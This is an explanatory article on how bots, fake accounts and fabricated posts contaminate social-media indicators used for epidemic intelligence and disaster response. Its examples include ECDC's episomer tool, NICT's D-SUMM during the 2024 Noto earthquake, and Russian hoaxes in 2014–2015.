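# Fake accounts, bots and the manipulation of social media signals in public-health and crisis monitoring

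## How are public posts turned into health and emergency signals?

Health agencies and emergency managers use public social media posts to spot outbreaks, estimate how much illness is going around and find people who need help. They turn the posts into counts, maps and lists, known as indicators. Fake accounts, automated accounts and invented reports can distort these indicators, whether or not the people behind them intend to mislead an agency. Most of the posts come from microblogs, services for short public messages such as X (formerly Twitter), Weibo and Bluesky. Researchers use the term social sensing for treating such posts as observations of events in the world, much as a weather service treats thermometer readings, although the author of a post may be joking, repeating a rumour or lying.

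### Why agencies read posts

Official disease figures mostly come from visits to clinics. A standard flu indicator in the United States is the share of outpatient visits that are for influenza-like illness, so it misses a feverish person who stays at home. That person may well post about the fever on the first evening. This makes posts of interest for epidemic intelligence, the collection, filtering and verification of reports about possible health threats. *Survey of Text-based Epidemic Intelligence* (Joshi, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that more than 60% of first reports of epidemics come from informal sources. That estimate dates from 2011 and covers informal sources of every kind, so it does not show how much microblogs in particular add.

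The gain in speed is easier to see in emergencies. During the July 2017 floods in Kyushu, the prefectural government of Oita learned from posts that the water had carried away a railway bridge, and it told the railway company, which did not yet know. This account comes from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which built the software Oita was using and so had an interest in reporting a success.

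Posts also come from places that officials are not monitoring. After the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, there were too few shelters, and many people slept in their cars or gathered outside the designated sites. According to ITU-AJ (2017), a Japanese telecommunications association, the Cabinet Secretariat set up a team that searched Twitter for these people's needs and passed its findings to the local disaster headquarters. The official in charge thought the information was most useful just after the earthquake, when the affected municipalities were in disarray.

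Public posts also give incomplete coverage because people choose what to share. NICT has written that it saw the limits of relying on volunteered information after using its software in drills and real disasters. Joshi and colleagues note that people may mention stigmatized illnesses too rarely for an outbreak to be visible.

The practice is about fifteen years old. Flu estimates from Twitter posts go back to November 2011, and the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 prompted NICT to begin work on its disaster software. Staff at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's infectious disease agency, used to go through the posts of selected experts and organisations by hand. In October 2020 the agency released an automated tool, epitweetr, which it retired after X changed the terms of access to its data.

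### One post on its way through episomer

Epitweetr's successor is episomer, a free, open-source package for the statistical programming language R. It collects posts from Bluesky and looks for unusual increases in talk about a disease in a particular place. Espinosa and Orchard's *episomer* (2026) appeared in the public library of R packages on 18 March 2026, and ECDC announced the launch on 6 May 2026, according to the news feed The Edge of Epidemiology (2026). The tool remains in use, and a European epidemiology conference scheduled a hands-on workshop on it for 17 November 2026 (ESCAIDE, *Episomer*). Bluesky is still the only platform it covers, but others are planned.

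ECDC's *episomer* software finds Bluesky posts by keyword. ECDC staff maintain a list of topics, each with one or more search queries, and the software sends these queries to Bluesky's search service at regular intervals. One sample query in the user documentation picks up posts that contain the words for measles and fever, in English or Spanish, and leaves out any that mention vaccination. Suppose a parent writes in one of these languages that three children from a school in Lyon are in bed with measles and fever. The query would find that post. If the parent added that the children had missed their vaccination, the query would exclude the post and nobody at ECDC would see it by this route.

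In *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence*, which sets out how ECDC staff should use episomer, Espinosa (2026) expected about 150,000 Bluesky posts a month. That is only about 5,000 a day across all diseases and countries. When a topic draws more posts than episomer can fetch in the time available, it completes the smaller topics first, on the reasoning that such a widely discussed subject is probably already known.

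Many monitoring systems then classify each post for relevance, because a keyword match proves little. Joshi and colleagues contrast "I have the flu", which reports an illness, with "Flu is common in winters", which does not. It can also matter who is ill, because thousands of people may write about a single case when the patient is a celebrity. In disasters, the problem is the number of posts. NICT searched less than half a day of tweets from the September 2015 floods in Japan for the word "rescue" and got more than 10,000 hits, far too many to read while people were waiting on roofs.

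A relevance classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. In *CrisisSense-LLM*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an open language model, Llama 2, on more than 60,000 labelled disaster tweets to identify the type of disaster, whether the post was informative, and what kind of need or aid it concerned. The model's overall accuracy across the labels was 63.8%. Models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, so this figure should not be taken as the current limit. But even a better classifier of this kind sorts posts by what they are about, not by whether they are true, so it can accept an invented plea for rescue. A clearly written fake may pass more easily than a real plea typed in a panic.

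Episomer uses keyword queries for this. ECDC staff also train a classifier, but it sorts the alerts produced later, not individual posts. The Lyon post therefore goes straight to the next step, where the software looks for a place name in the text. A machine learning model picks out the words most likely to be a location, and episomer looks them up in GeoNames, a public database, using about 500,000 names of populated places by default. Each match gets a score, which is higher for large places and lower for names that are also ordinary words, such as the town of Fair Play in Colorado. If no match scores high enough, the post is given no location and counts only towards the world total.

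"Lyon" is easy to locate, so the post is counted for France. Because the location is taken from the text, the post would be counted the same way even if its author lived in Montreal or had never been near a school in Lyon.

Next, episomer adds the post to a total for its topic, day and country. This protects privacy, since the totals contain no personal data, and ECDC keeps them for about six months but the posts for only three. But the totals also leave out most of what a sceptical reader would want to know. For example, five posts by one person count the same as five posts by five people. The software does record how many of the posts came from a list of "important users", accounts that the agency has reason to trust.

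The software then uses a statistical rule to calculate an expected range from the previous seven days, and issues an alert if the total for the latest 24 hours is above it. With default settings, an email goes out within about three and a half hours of the posts. The email lists the number of posts, the threshold, the most common words, links and hashtags, and the percentage of posts from important users. It also gives a category, such as signal, event, threat or discard, assigned by a classifier trained on alerts that staff have labelled by hand. ECDC lets each subscriber choose whether to receive alerts based on a single post. Receiving them might be sensible for a rare and dangerous disease, but it means that the parent in Lyon could set off an alert alone.

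An ECDC duty officer, available at all hours, then works with colleagues to check the alert against official sources or the agency's own contacts. Checking a report against an independent source is called corroboration. In the Lyon case, they might call the French health authorities, who would either know of the measles cases or be able to find out. Espinosa is explicit that no episomer data goes directly into anything the agency produces. If staff follow this procedure, a false alert takes up their time but does not become an announcement of an outbreak. However, the procedure alone does not show how often the checks catch mistakes.

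### Four kinds of output

Agencies take four kinds of output from posts: alerts, such as those from episomer, nowcasts of disease levels, individual reports, and measures of opinion. Bad data harms each kind differently.

An alert means only that Bluesky carries more posts than usual about measles and France. More measles cases in France could cause the increase, but so could a television drama, a politician's remark, or a few dozen invented posts on a quiet day. Alerts handle constant errors fairly well, because if the same number of irrelevant posts arrives every day, those posts become part of the expected level and don't trigger an alert.

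A nowcast estimates the present level of something, such as flu, before official figures arrive. A constant surplus of irrelevant posts can inflate the estimate for as long as it lasts. The HealthTweets project, for example, used software to pick out flu-related tweets and turn them into daily and weekly estimates of flu activity for the United States, its regions and its states. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University distributed the estimates, but CMU Delphi's *Twitter Stream* has had no updates since 2020. Another nowcast from the group, CMU Delphi's *ILI Nearby Nowcast*, combined several data sources to estimate flu-like illness a week before the first official report, until it stopped in September 2022.

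Nowcasts can also go wrong without any bad posts, because they rely on a past relation between online behaviour and illness. CMU Delphi's *Digital Surveillance Sensors* urged caution during the COVID-19 pandemic with ILI Nearby and Google Flu Trends, a well-known nowcast based on search queries. Both were built for seasonal flu, and widespread fear of a new virus could change that relation.

Rescuers need individual reports, so some systems give them information from posts without first combining it into a total. A clear example is NICT's DISAANA, a question answering system that concentrates on what has happened and where (ITU-AJ, 2021). When a user asks what is in short supply in Kumamoto, the software extracts answers such as sanitary products from current tweets. The Japan Times (2015) reported that it showed posts as pins on a map and warned users of possibly unfounded rumours. NICT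 says the analysis takes about five seconds from the moment of posting. For around a month after the Kumamoto earthquake, Twitter supplied every tweet instead of the usual 10% sample. A companion system, D-SUMM, groups damage reports by area and type, so officials can see how many concern injuries, collapsed buildings or requests for rescue.

In such a system, a single false report can send a crew to an empty house. NICT's engineers took this risk seriously from early on, at least for jokes. Their presentation on the confusion of disaster information included a report of a man pinned between servers in a server room, alongside reports of fires and a tsunami, and marked it as a joke. NICT compiled a dictionary of 47,000 expressions that suggest jokes, past disasters and the like, to keep such material out of the system's answers. This kind of dictionary helps filter out jokes but is much less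 useful against someone who wants to be believed and writes a false report in plain words.

Public trials of DISAANA began in April 2015 and those of D-SUMM in October 2016. The Japanese company NEC started a commercial service based on both in July 2020. It is unclear whether the free public versions still operate.

Measures of opinion or concern are the hardest of the four to check. Here the posts are evidence of what people feel, such as how frightened they are of a disease or how willing they are to take a vaccine. In a 2016 study described by Joshi and colleagues, Ofoghi and colleagues classified the emotions in tweets that named diseases, on the hypothesis that a real health threat would show up as a change in public mood. This was research, not a service that an agency kept running. An official can telephone Lyon about an alert, and a nowcast can be checked against clinic figures a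 week or two later. Public mood can be checked only against surveys, which are slow and ask a different sample of people. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether the posts come from the public.

### Bots, fake accounts and fabricated reports

A social bot is an account whose posts come wholly or partly from software. Many bots are openly automated, and some provide a public service, such as relaying earthquake readings. A fake account is one that misrepresents who runs it. A person can run one or many fake accounts by hand, without software. When one operator has many fake accounts, researchers call them Sybil accounts. A fabricated report is a post that describes an illness, incident or need that its author knows to be invented.

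Fabricated reports, bots and fake accounts often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A teenager who posts a made-up story about a trapped grandmother, using their real name and their own phone, has fabricated a report without a bot or a fake account. Someone who shares the story in good faith has not fabricated anything, but their post may mislead a rescuer just as badly.

Contamination is the presence in a dataset of posts that do not come from the people the indicator is meant to measure, so what counts as contamination depends on the indicator. A newspaper's post about measles in Lyon contaminates a nowcast that should reflect people's own symptoms, but it may be the most useful post for an analyst who has just received an alert. A bot that reposts vaccine news every hour does a good deal of harm to a measure of public opinion about vaccines but none to a map of rescue requests.

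Episomer relies on words, place names and post counts to get from a query to an email, and an invented post can supply all of these as well as a true one. The percentage of posts from important users gives the analyst only a weak hint about who is posting, because the first person to report a real outbreak may well be a parent who is not on any list of important users.

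## Who posts fabricated content, and are monitoring systems the target?

Most people who post fabricated content want something from the public, such as money, attention or political influence. If a health agency counts their posts, they unintentionally make its indicator less accurate. An attacker who deliberately targets a monitoring system writes posts to change what the agency sees, and it hardly matters whether anyone else reads them.

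In *Hidden Agendas for Online Vaccination*, Broniatowski (2019) similarly listed the distortion of people's impressions of public opinion separately from the distortion of attempts to measure it. The same posts can do both. A flood of anti-vaccine messages may persuade parents, and researchers who count the messages, that many people refuse vaccines. Researchers can therefore seldom infer what the operator intended from the damage to an indicator.

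### What the posters gain

*Malicious Actors on Twitter* (2019), by Amelia Jamison, David Broniatowski and Sandra Quinn, is a guide to the kinds of account that public health researchers are likely to encounter. Four kinds are automated. Traditional spambots send out advertising and links in bulk, while social spambots imitate ordinary users. Content polluters spread malware, unwanted advertising and disruptive material, and fake followers make other accounts look popular. The guide also covers trolls, human users who post to provoke, and treats trolls who work for a state as a separate threat. According to the University of Maryland School of Public Health, where Jamison and Quinn worked, some of these accounts may mainly aim to oppose public health, while others use vaccines as clickbait to win followers, sell products or spread malware.

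These categories describe how an account behaves. Knowing what the account's operator gains is often more useful to someone running a monitor, because that affects which subject the operator will turn to next.

State operators try to weaken trust in a rival's institutions or to make their own government look competent. *Disinformation and Epidemics* (Bernard, Bowsher and colleagues, 2021) describes Russian accounts that argued on both sides of the vaccine debate in the United States, which deepened an existing division. It also describes a network of 23,750 accounts that Twitter removed in June 2020 and attributed to China, along with about 150,000 more that amplified it. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that this campaign had begun by October 2019 with propaganda about the Hong Kong protests and later moved to COVID-19, praising China's response. An outbreak can thus attract a large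 set of fake accounts that already have a posting history. Russian operators have also invented whole emergencies, but those hoaxes, too, were written for the public.

Sellers of health products can move just as fast. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Ebola on 17 May 2026, two days after the first confirmed reports. *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours* (2026), by the physician Céline Gounder, describes a supplement company that soon used the outbreak to sell zinc and vitamin D. The company tagged its video "Ebola", "norovirus" and "hantavirus", so a keyword search for any of the three diseases could have returned an advertisement. An astrologer linked past outbreaks to the positions of the planets and offered paid readings. Nothing suggests that either account was fake, but their posts would still contaminate a count of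 people's illnesses.

Other accounts earn money from views alone, so they need only a subject that draws a crowd. In November 2025, X began to show where accounts are based. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) reported that several accounts posing as American supporters of President Trump appeared to be in Nigeria, Pakistan or Thailand. CBS News found that some of the accounts run from abroad were verified. Axios gave two possible motives, foreign influence and X's payments to creators with large audiences, but an account's location doesn't show which applies. The locations are also uncertain. X warns that travel can affect them, and it soon withdrew the information on where accounts had been created. The accounts Axios described posted about politics, but posts about a dramatic emergency can earn money from views in the same way. This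 is one suspected motive for the false rescue requests that followed Japan's Noto earthquake in January 2024.

Fraudsters post fabricated content to get clicks or payments. George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* reports that content polluters shared anti-vaccine messages 75% more than average users. The researchers thought the messages were bait for advertisements and malicious websites. If they were right, the operators may have had no view on vaccines, yet a measure of vaccine opinion would have counted them as opponents.

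Hoaxers mostly want a reaction. The post about the man supposedly pinned between servers, which NICT's engineers marked as a joke, is a harmless example. There is less research on hoaxers than on bots, perhaps because a person who posts one invented story under their own name leaves no network of accounts to find.

Activists might want to affect the data itself. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes data poisoning, in which people feed false data to a system so that it performs badly, as a way for the public to pressure technology companies. One person can do this alone, but an organised group can coordinate the false entries. The idea also applies to systems that produce simple counts, such as one that estimates the number of cars on a road from data the public supplies. A disease map built from posts works in much the same way, so a group that objected to health surveillance could use the same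 tactic.

### Who runs fake accounts now

Many of these operators can buy from the same suppliers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes an index of prices for the text-message verifications needed to open fake accounts. A verification for X cost about ten US cents on average. The customers include scammers, people who want to look popular and those who run influence campaigns.

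Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), working for a research centre accredited by NATO, bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms in late 2025. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, they identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement and examined what else those accounts promoted. Most of it was non-political, including cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotion, but political content had grown from year to year, and posts praising China's military strength had increased markedly. In an earlier test for the same centre, Bay and Fredheim judged that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial. Yet as many as four in five of the accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content, so the same account may promote both products and political parties.

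This evidence comes from services that anyone can buy, which states may not need. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge work, said state operators are hard to see because they often use their own closed infrastructure, though he suspected they outsource some of the work. The commercial share of the open market is therefore a poor guide to how much of all fake activity is commercial.

Much of what the market sells would also have no effect on a system like episomer, which counts posts and ignores likes and followers. Comments are more of a problem because they can include the names of a disease and a place. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also report an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text to blend into real conversations. A monitoring system can exclude a repeated advertisement fairly easily, but it has more trouble with many differently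 worded posts about, for example, a feverish child.

### Five effects on a monitor

Whatever the motive, fabricated posts can mislead a monitor or its staff in five ways:

- A false alarm: during the 2018 Nipah virus outbreak in Kerala, India, social media carried false reports that the virus had spread to unaffected areas, according to *Outbreak communication challenges when misinformation spreads on social media* (2019).
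- A hidden event: twenty parents report a new illness, but their posts are lost among thousands of invented ones.
- A wrong location: in May 2026, an X user presented a photograph apparently taken during a ship evacuation in Tenerife as evidence that the Ebola outbreak in central Africa was staged.
- A wrong picture of needs or opinion: trolls who post equally for and against vaccines make a population that mostly supports vaccination look evenly divided.
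- Overloaded reviewers: staff spend the morning checking invented rescue requests while real ones wait.

The false reports from Kerala may have come from frightened people who believed them, but they would have affected an alert system in the same way as deliberate fabrications. Joshi and colleagues list false posts by malicious users among the reasons reducing false alerts remains an open research problem.

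Hidden events are harder to picture, and Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, offer a useful way to think about them. They treat any observed quantity, such as a weekly number of posts, as a sum:

observed count = signal + systematic noise + random noise

The signal is the part of online activity that real illness causes. Systematic noise has some other consistent cause, such as news coverage. The share of the total that comes from noise is called deceptiveness. If 10 posts come from people who are ill and 90 do not, the deceptiveness is 0.9. Deceptiveness can be very high without any manipulation. The United States had two human cases of rabies in 2013, but the disease is so well known that it generates a lot of online activity.

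Fabricated posts would add to the noise. They could also hide an outbreak in a system like episomer, which bases its expected range on the previous seven days. A week of invented posts would raise that range, so a real increase might not exceed it. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* warns that propaganda could also obscure reports of new diseases in countries whose governments control the press and the internet.

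The location errors that fake accounts cause depend on how a system assigns locations to posts. Allem and Ferrara (2018), in *Could social bots pose a threat to public health?*, note that social bots may list a name and location to pass as human, which would put their posts in the wrong place on a map based on user profiles. Episomer uses place names in the text, so if an account in Thailand wrote about an imaginary outbreak in Ohio, the post would be mapped to Ohio.

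The example of the evenly divided trolls comes from Broniatowski's comments on the Twitter research, which KQED reported. He pointed to surveys showing that the vast majority of Americans support vaccination. If 90 of 100 real users support it and 100 trolls split evenly, measured support falls from 90% to 70%, so trolls can distort the result without favouring either side as a group.

In 2011, the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, complained that social media had made the background noise of rumours much louder and important reports harder to detect. But she also said social media had made it extremely hard for countries to hide an international health threat (Medical Xpress, 2011). *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, a more recent review, says that fake accounts force health teams to spend effort cleaning data and checking it against reliable sources. Teams have to do this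 work even when they catch every fake.

### Would anyone attack a monitor on purpose?

In 2014, researchers who had studied the errors of Google Flu Trends warned that the people whose behaviour a system measures may manipulate it for economic or political gain. They called this "red team" dynamics, in contrast to the "blue team" changes that a company makes to its own service. They did not think such manipulation had affected Google Flu Trends, but they cited political campaigns and companies that worked to make their candidate or product trend on Twitter because they knew journalists watched it. They also cited people who used social media to spread rumours about share prices. The researchers concluded that better monitoring would make manipulation more tempting.

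The temptation to manipulate a system depends on what the manipulator stands to gain. A campaign that fakes a trend gets news coverage, whereas a false episomer alert about Lyon leads only to a telephone call between health officials. The warning therefore seems to apply most to systems whose output is public or is acted on before anyone has checked it, such as a map of rescue requests.

States might have stronger reasons to target monitoring systems. The Belfer Center's *Weaponizing Digital Health Intelligence* suggests that a state might want to exaggerate or cover up an outbreak, conceal an attack with a biological weapon, or provoke an expensive false alarm that discredits the authorities. The paper is speculative and concerns hackers who change data inside official systems. The same motives apply to fabricated posts, but posts are a weaker method because officials can still check rumours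 against laboratory results, which a hacker could alter.

*How Hackers and Spies Could Sabotage the Coronavirus Fight*, an essay from early 2020, noted that no sabotage of health care by hackers or intelligence agencies had come to light, apart from criminal extortion of hospitals. There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attack on a public-health monitoring system using fabricated posts. Such attacks may be rare or may go unnoticed.

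Deliberate attempts to mislead monitoring systems are plausibly rare, given the motives described above. Sellers, fraudsters and accounts that earn money from views gain nothing by misleading an epidemiologist. A state that wants to cause panic or distrust can address the public directly, without relying on an agency to believe the posts, fail to corroborate them and then act on them publicly.

But the lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that monitoring systems are not targeted, because an attack would be easy to miss. Priedhorsky and colleagues describe how news coverage can cause a surge of online activity about a disease even when the number of cases has not changed. On a chart of daily totals, a surge of fabricated posts could look the same. An analyst who calls Lyon and learns that there is no measles can discard the alert without finding out who wrote the posts. Once ECDC has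 deleted the posts, an investigator would have only the totals to examine. An attack that hid an outbreak might leave even less to investigate, because there would be no alert. When official figures later revealed the outbreak, staff could reasonably assume that few patients had posted about it.

Deliberate attacks are probably rare where staff check every alert, mainly because they would achieve little. This judgement is based on attackers' likely motives, since few agencies seem to have looked for attacks. An agency could test it with modest effort by sampling discarded alerts while the original posts still exist and checking whether coordinated accounts wrote those posts.

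## What have fake reports done in real emergencies?

The best-documented case of false reports in a disaster followed the earthquake that struck Japan's Noto Peninsula, in Ishikawa prefecture, on 1 January 2024 and killed hundreds of people. Within hours, X users were posting false pleas for rescue, some with addresses that do not exist. NICT's D-SUMM software was collecting disaster posts at the time, so there is a record of how they affected a working system. Nothing suggests that the people posting the false pleas were thinking of that system.

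### How many rescue requests were false

D-SUMM read a 10% sample of Japanese-language posts. In the 24 hours after the earthquake, it extracted 16,739 reports of damage or need, 1,091 of them about rescue. The software looks for hoaxes by searching for posts that contradict each other. If one post asks for help at an address in the city of Suzu and another warns that no such address exists, D-SUMM puts a warning mark beside the request. It marked 254 rescue posts. NICT staff later examined these posts and judged 104 false, according to Torisawa (2024), *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*, a presentation to a government study group.

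From their desks, the staff looked up addresses, read other posts by whoever had first asked for help, compared the requests with news reports about hoaxes, and checked whether X had suspended the account. Torisawa warned that nobody had verified the results on the ground and that the real number of false posts could be higher or lower.

*False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, a short summary of the NICT work, puts the share of false rescue requests at roughly 10% (104 of 1,091). But NICT staff checked only posts that someone had contradicted. They did not check more than 800 other rescue reports, so a false request that nobody challenged would have passed as genuine.

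The overall figure also hides large differences between places:

| Place named in the post | Rescue posts | Marked as possibly false | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wajima | 306 | 150 | 0 |
| Suzu | 268 | 8 | 8 |
| Nanao | 101 | 96 | 96 |
| Ishikawa, no town identified | 219 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only counted posts would have concluded that Nanao needed about a third as much rescue work as Wajima, but hardly any of the requests from Nanao were real. This is one of the clearest examples of contamination in the field. D-SUMM did mark the 96 posts, and one contradicting post was enough for it to do so. There is no sign that an official sent anyone to Nanao because of the list.

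In Wajima, by contrast, five contradicting posts led the software to mark 150 requests, and staff could not show that any of them was false. NICT also saw posts that wrongly called genuine reports hoaxes, which it had not seen before in its years of running D-SUMM. A mistaken or malicious warning can therefore cast doubt on dozens of real requests for help at once.

NICT compared these results with the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016. In the 24 hours after the main shock, 573 of 19,095 reports were about rescue, or 3%, compared with 6.5% after Noto. NICT found only one probable false request. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from Japan's communications ministry (MIC), counts that request among the 573, but Torisawa's breakdown places it after the foreshock and lists none after the main shock.

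The rise from one to 104 is too large to dismiss, but the method may account for some of it. Torisawa's tables list 15 contradicting posts for Noto and only four for Kumamoto. If people in 2016 were less willing to challenge suspicious pleas, D-SUMM would have had fewer chances to mark them.

X gave the ministry a much larger figure, listing about 21,000 posts on "rescue requests" among the main posts containing false or misleading information about the earthquake. Scaling up NICT's 104 from a 10% sample gives only about 1,000. X may have counted over a longer period or included copies that D-SUMM removes as duplicates, so the two figures are not really comparable.

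### Copied pleas and payment for views

Many of the false pleas were copies. For *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) of the University of Tokyo collected 2.3 million Japanese-language X posts from the first three days that contained the word "earthquake". They then searched the posts with keywords linked to false information, such as "#SOS" and "artificial earthquake", for near-identical texts from at least ten accounts. They found 3,938 copied posts that followed 54 patterns, including one text with 1,742 copies.

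The researchers estimated each user's language from the profile text. By this measure, people who do not use Japanese wrote 91.9% of the copies but only about 17% of all the posts collected. They also wrote 70% of the posts tagged "#SOS" or with the Japanese for "help me".

The copies were not all false. Some offered sympathy, and others repeated an eyewitness's video and words from the aircraft collision at Haneda airport on 2 January. The copied rescue requests contained both real and invented addresses. The typical words in one cluster included "Nanao", "son" and "trapped", so many of the 96 posts that NICT judged false there may have been copies of one story.

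Copying a plea for help can do harm even when the plea is true. One family's request may appear on a map as ten, and the copies keep circulating after the family has been rescued. According to Automaton's *Japanese netizens and Nigerian engagement farmers form miraculous friendship*, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported that copies of real calls for help made it hard to identify the original writers and carry out rescues.

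Japanese users call the accounts responsible "impression zombies". An impression is one display of a post on someone's screen. In a talk covered by ABU's *Look out! The world of fake news & impression zombies* (2024), NHK's Kaori Iida said these accounts crowd around popular posts, copying messages or adding meaningless words.

The accounts do this for money. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times*, an analysis from March 2024, points out that X began sharing advertising revenue with users in August 2023, less than five months before the earthquake. To qualify, users had to buy a subscription and collect five million impressions in three months, according to Unseen Japan's *"Impression Zombies" Are Making Japanese Social Media Worse*. The article also describes NHK's interview with a man in Pakistan who earned the equivalent of about $57 a month. He had replied to posts about the earthquake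 with single words such as "Wow", and each reply could bring him 10,000 impressions or more. At 10,000 impressions per reply, he would reach five million with about 500 replies, or five or six a day for three months.

The rewards are small by Japanese standards. The journalist Jun Hori, whose book is the subject of *Disaster and Disinformation*, says it takes a few million views to earn 10,000 yen. Unseen Japan cites first payments of $100 to $250 for creators with around 10,000 followers, but even $100 would nearly triple the Pakistani man's monthly income.

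The evidence that payment caused the copying is good but indirect. The copying appeared soon after the payments began, and someone who does not speak Japanese has few other reasons to repost a plea from Nanao. Shibuya and Nakazato also assigned motives, including goodwill and the desire for views, but they inferred these from the wording of posts mentioned in news articles and had no payment records. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* notes that X had also weakened its content checks since Elon Musk bought it, so payment was not the only change on the platform.

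On 1 January, X's list of trending topics included "artificial earthquake", a conspiracy theory that someone had set off the disaster deliberately. Shibuya and Nakazato think this may have increased the number of posts about it. The copying accounts often attached the phrase to unrelated material. An NHK analysis counted 250,000 posts mentioning the theory in roughly the first day, but that figure doesn't show how many people believed it, because keyword counts also include denials, warnings and spam.

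Fake posts also affected Yahoo! Realtime Search, a public tool run by the Japanese company LINE Yahoo that shows what people are discussing on X. Users complained that copied and invented posts were crowding out real news, and in 2024 the company announced that it would add a filter against impression zombies. This shows that the company took the contamination seriously, but it did not indicate how well the filter would work. In the summer of 2024, several X users falsely claimed that heavy rain had made the Tama River flood in the Tokyo area. Old pictures helped the claim become a trending topic. No one was hurt, but a vice-governor of Tokyo told people to rely on official websites.

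### What the false reports cost rescuers

In July 2024, Ishikawa police arrested a 25-year-old man from Saitama prefecture, near Tokyo. The Japan Times reported that he had posted about a dozen times on the evening of the Noto earthquake, claiming his family was trapped under a collapsed house. He had copied an address in Wajima from a map on his phone. Someone outside the prefecture saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured.

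The man admitted to the posts and said he had wanted a lot of responses. He was neither a bot nor an overseas copyist. A reader who wanted to help, not monitoring software, passed his story on.

His posts also show that the NICT figures, which include no false posts for Wajima, are incomplete. A 10% sample could easily have missed most of his dozen posts, and an address check could not have caught them because the address was real.

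Apart from this one journey, there is little evidence of how fake reports affect responders. The ministry's white paper says that false and misleading posts hindered swift rescue and recovery, but it doesn't say how many trips were wasted or rescues delayed. Shibuya and Nakazato write only that false requests could delay help for people who need it. This is plausible, since a crew at an empty address can't help elsewhere, but nobody seems to have measured the delay.

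From 5 January, the ministry asked X, LINE Yahoo, Meta and Google for daily reports on their response. X said it had labelled unrelated content as spam and suspended accounts that used QR codes in suspicious appeals for support. But when the ministry later questioned the companies, almost none gave a clear figure for the posts they had acted on in Japan, which has made measurement harder.

### The invented American disasters of 2014 and 2015

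An earlier and more elaborate hoax targeted St. Mary Parish, in the US state of Louisiana, on the morning of 11 September 2014. Residents received text messages warning of a toxic release from a local plant, Columbian Chemicals, and dozens of fake Twitter accounts posted hundreds of messages about an explosion. The hoaxers had doctored screenshots of CNN and built working copies of the websites of Louisiana newspapers and television stations. They also supplied a video in which the militant group ISIS appeared to claim responsibility.

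The parish's emergency director heard about the supposed disaster when a resident phoned him. He called the plant and learned that nothing had happened. The company publicly denied the story about two hours after the first text message. The newspaper whose website appeared in one of the screenshots called the posts bogus. The journalist Adrian Chen reconstructed these events in The New York Times Magazine in June 2015.

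The hoax reached local residents and officials but never spread widely. Gilad Lotan, a data scientist at the technology company Betaworks, concluded that bots ran many of the accounts. Betaworks's chief executive, John Borthwick, argued that the hoax failed partly because the fake accounts had so few connections to real people. Both Betaworks and Chen traced it to Russia, and Chen named the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that paid about 400 employees to post propaganda. The evidence for that attribution is persuasive but circumstantial. The operation probably used paid staff to prepare the material and automated accounts to repeat it.

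Chen found that many of the accounts from the Louisiana hoax also falsely announced an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta on 13 December 2014. A few real cases had frightened Americans that autumn. The hoaxers again used false news reports, and a video of people in protective suits moving a patient at what looked like the Atlanta airport. Their hashtag trended briefly in the city. The attribution depends largely on the overlap in accounts, so it is no firmer than that of the first hoax.

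Around Thanksgiving 2015, fake accounts spread a story that turkeys bought at Walmart had poisoned people in New York. New York had no such outbreak, and the story seems to have attracted little attention. In 2018, the Wall Street Journal linked the story to the Internet Research Agency using a list of the agency's accounts that Twitter had given to Congress. The attribution is stronger than in the earlier cases because Twitter could see technical data that outsiders could not.

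There is no evidence that any of the three hoaxes misled a monitoring system, although the Ebola and turkey stories combined an illness, a place and many posts, which is what episomer looks for. In Louisiana, one telephone call to the plant was enough to show that the report was false. An invented outbreak across a whole city would take longer to rule out because no single site could confirm that it was false.

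### Kumamoto in 2026 and other recent disasters

On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, ten years after the disaster that NICT had used for comparison. That night an X user posted a cry for help, claiming to be buried alive. The post had been viewed more than 300,000 times when NHK established that the address it gave did not exist, and the account is now suspended, according to Seol (2026), in *"외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산*. It is not publicly known who wrote the post or why. Rescue authorities warned that such reports could seriously disrupt their work, but no crew is reported to have set out because of this one.

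Other false material concerned a shopping centre damaged by an explosion after the earthquake. A YouTube video made with AI imitated a real broadcaster's news programme and drew tens of thousands of views. People also reused footage of a shopping centre from the Noto earthquake and claimed, without evidence, that foreigners had planted explosives. Although people had AI tools for making false reports in 2026, checking the address still exposed the false plea.

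The false plea was far less popular than a post from a user who claimed to have predicted the earthquake and its location. That post, which included a map, got more than 3.4 million views. It misled the public but would not have put a false pin on a rescue map, because it did not describe anyone in need.

The theory of an artificial earthquake also returned. The Straits Times' *Claims of man-made quake spread online in Japan after Kumamoto disaster* (2026) reported that both believers and people exploiting the platforms' reward systems were spreading it. A search with a commercial analysis tool also found hundreds of X posts mentioning artificial earthquakes in the days before the disaster, so some of the talk was unrelated to any current event.

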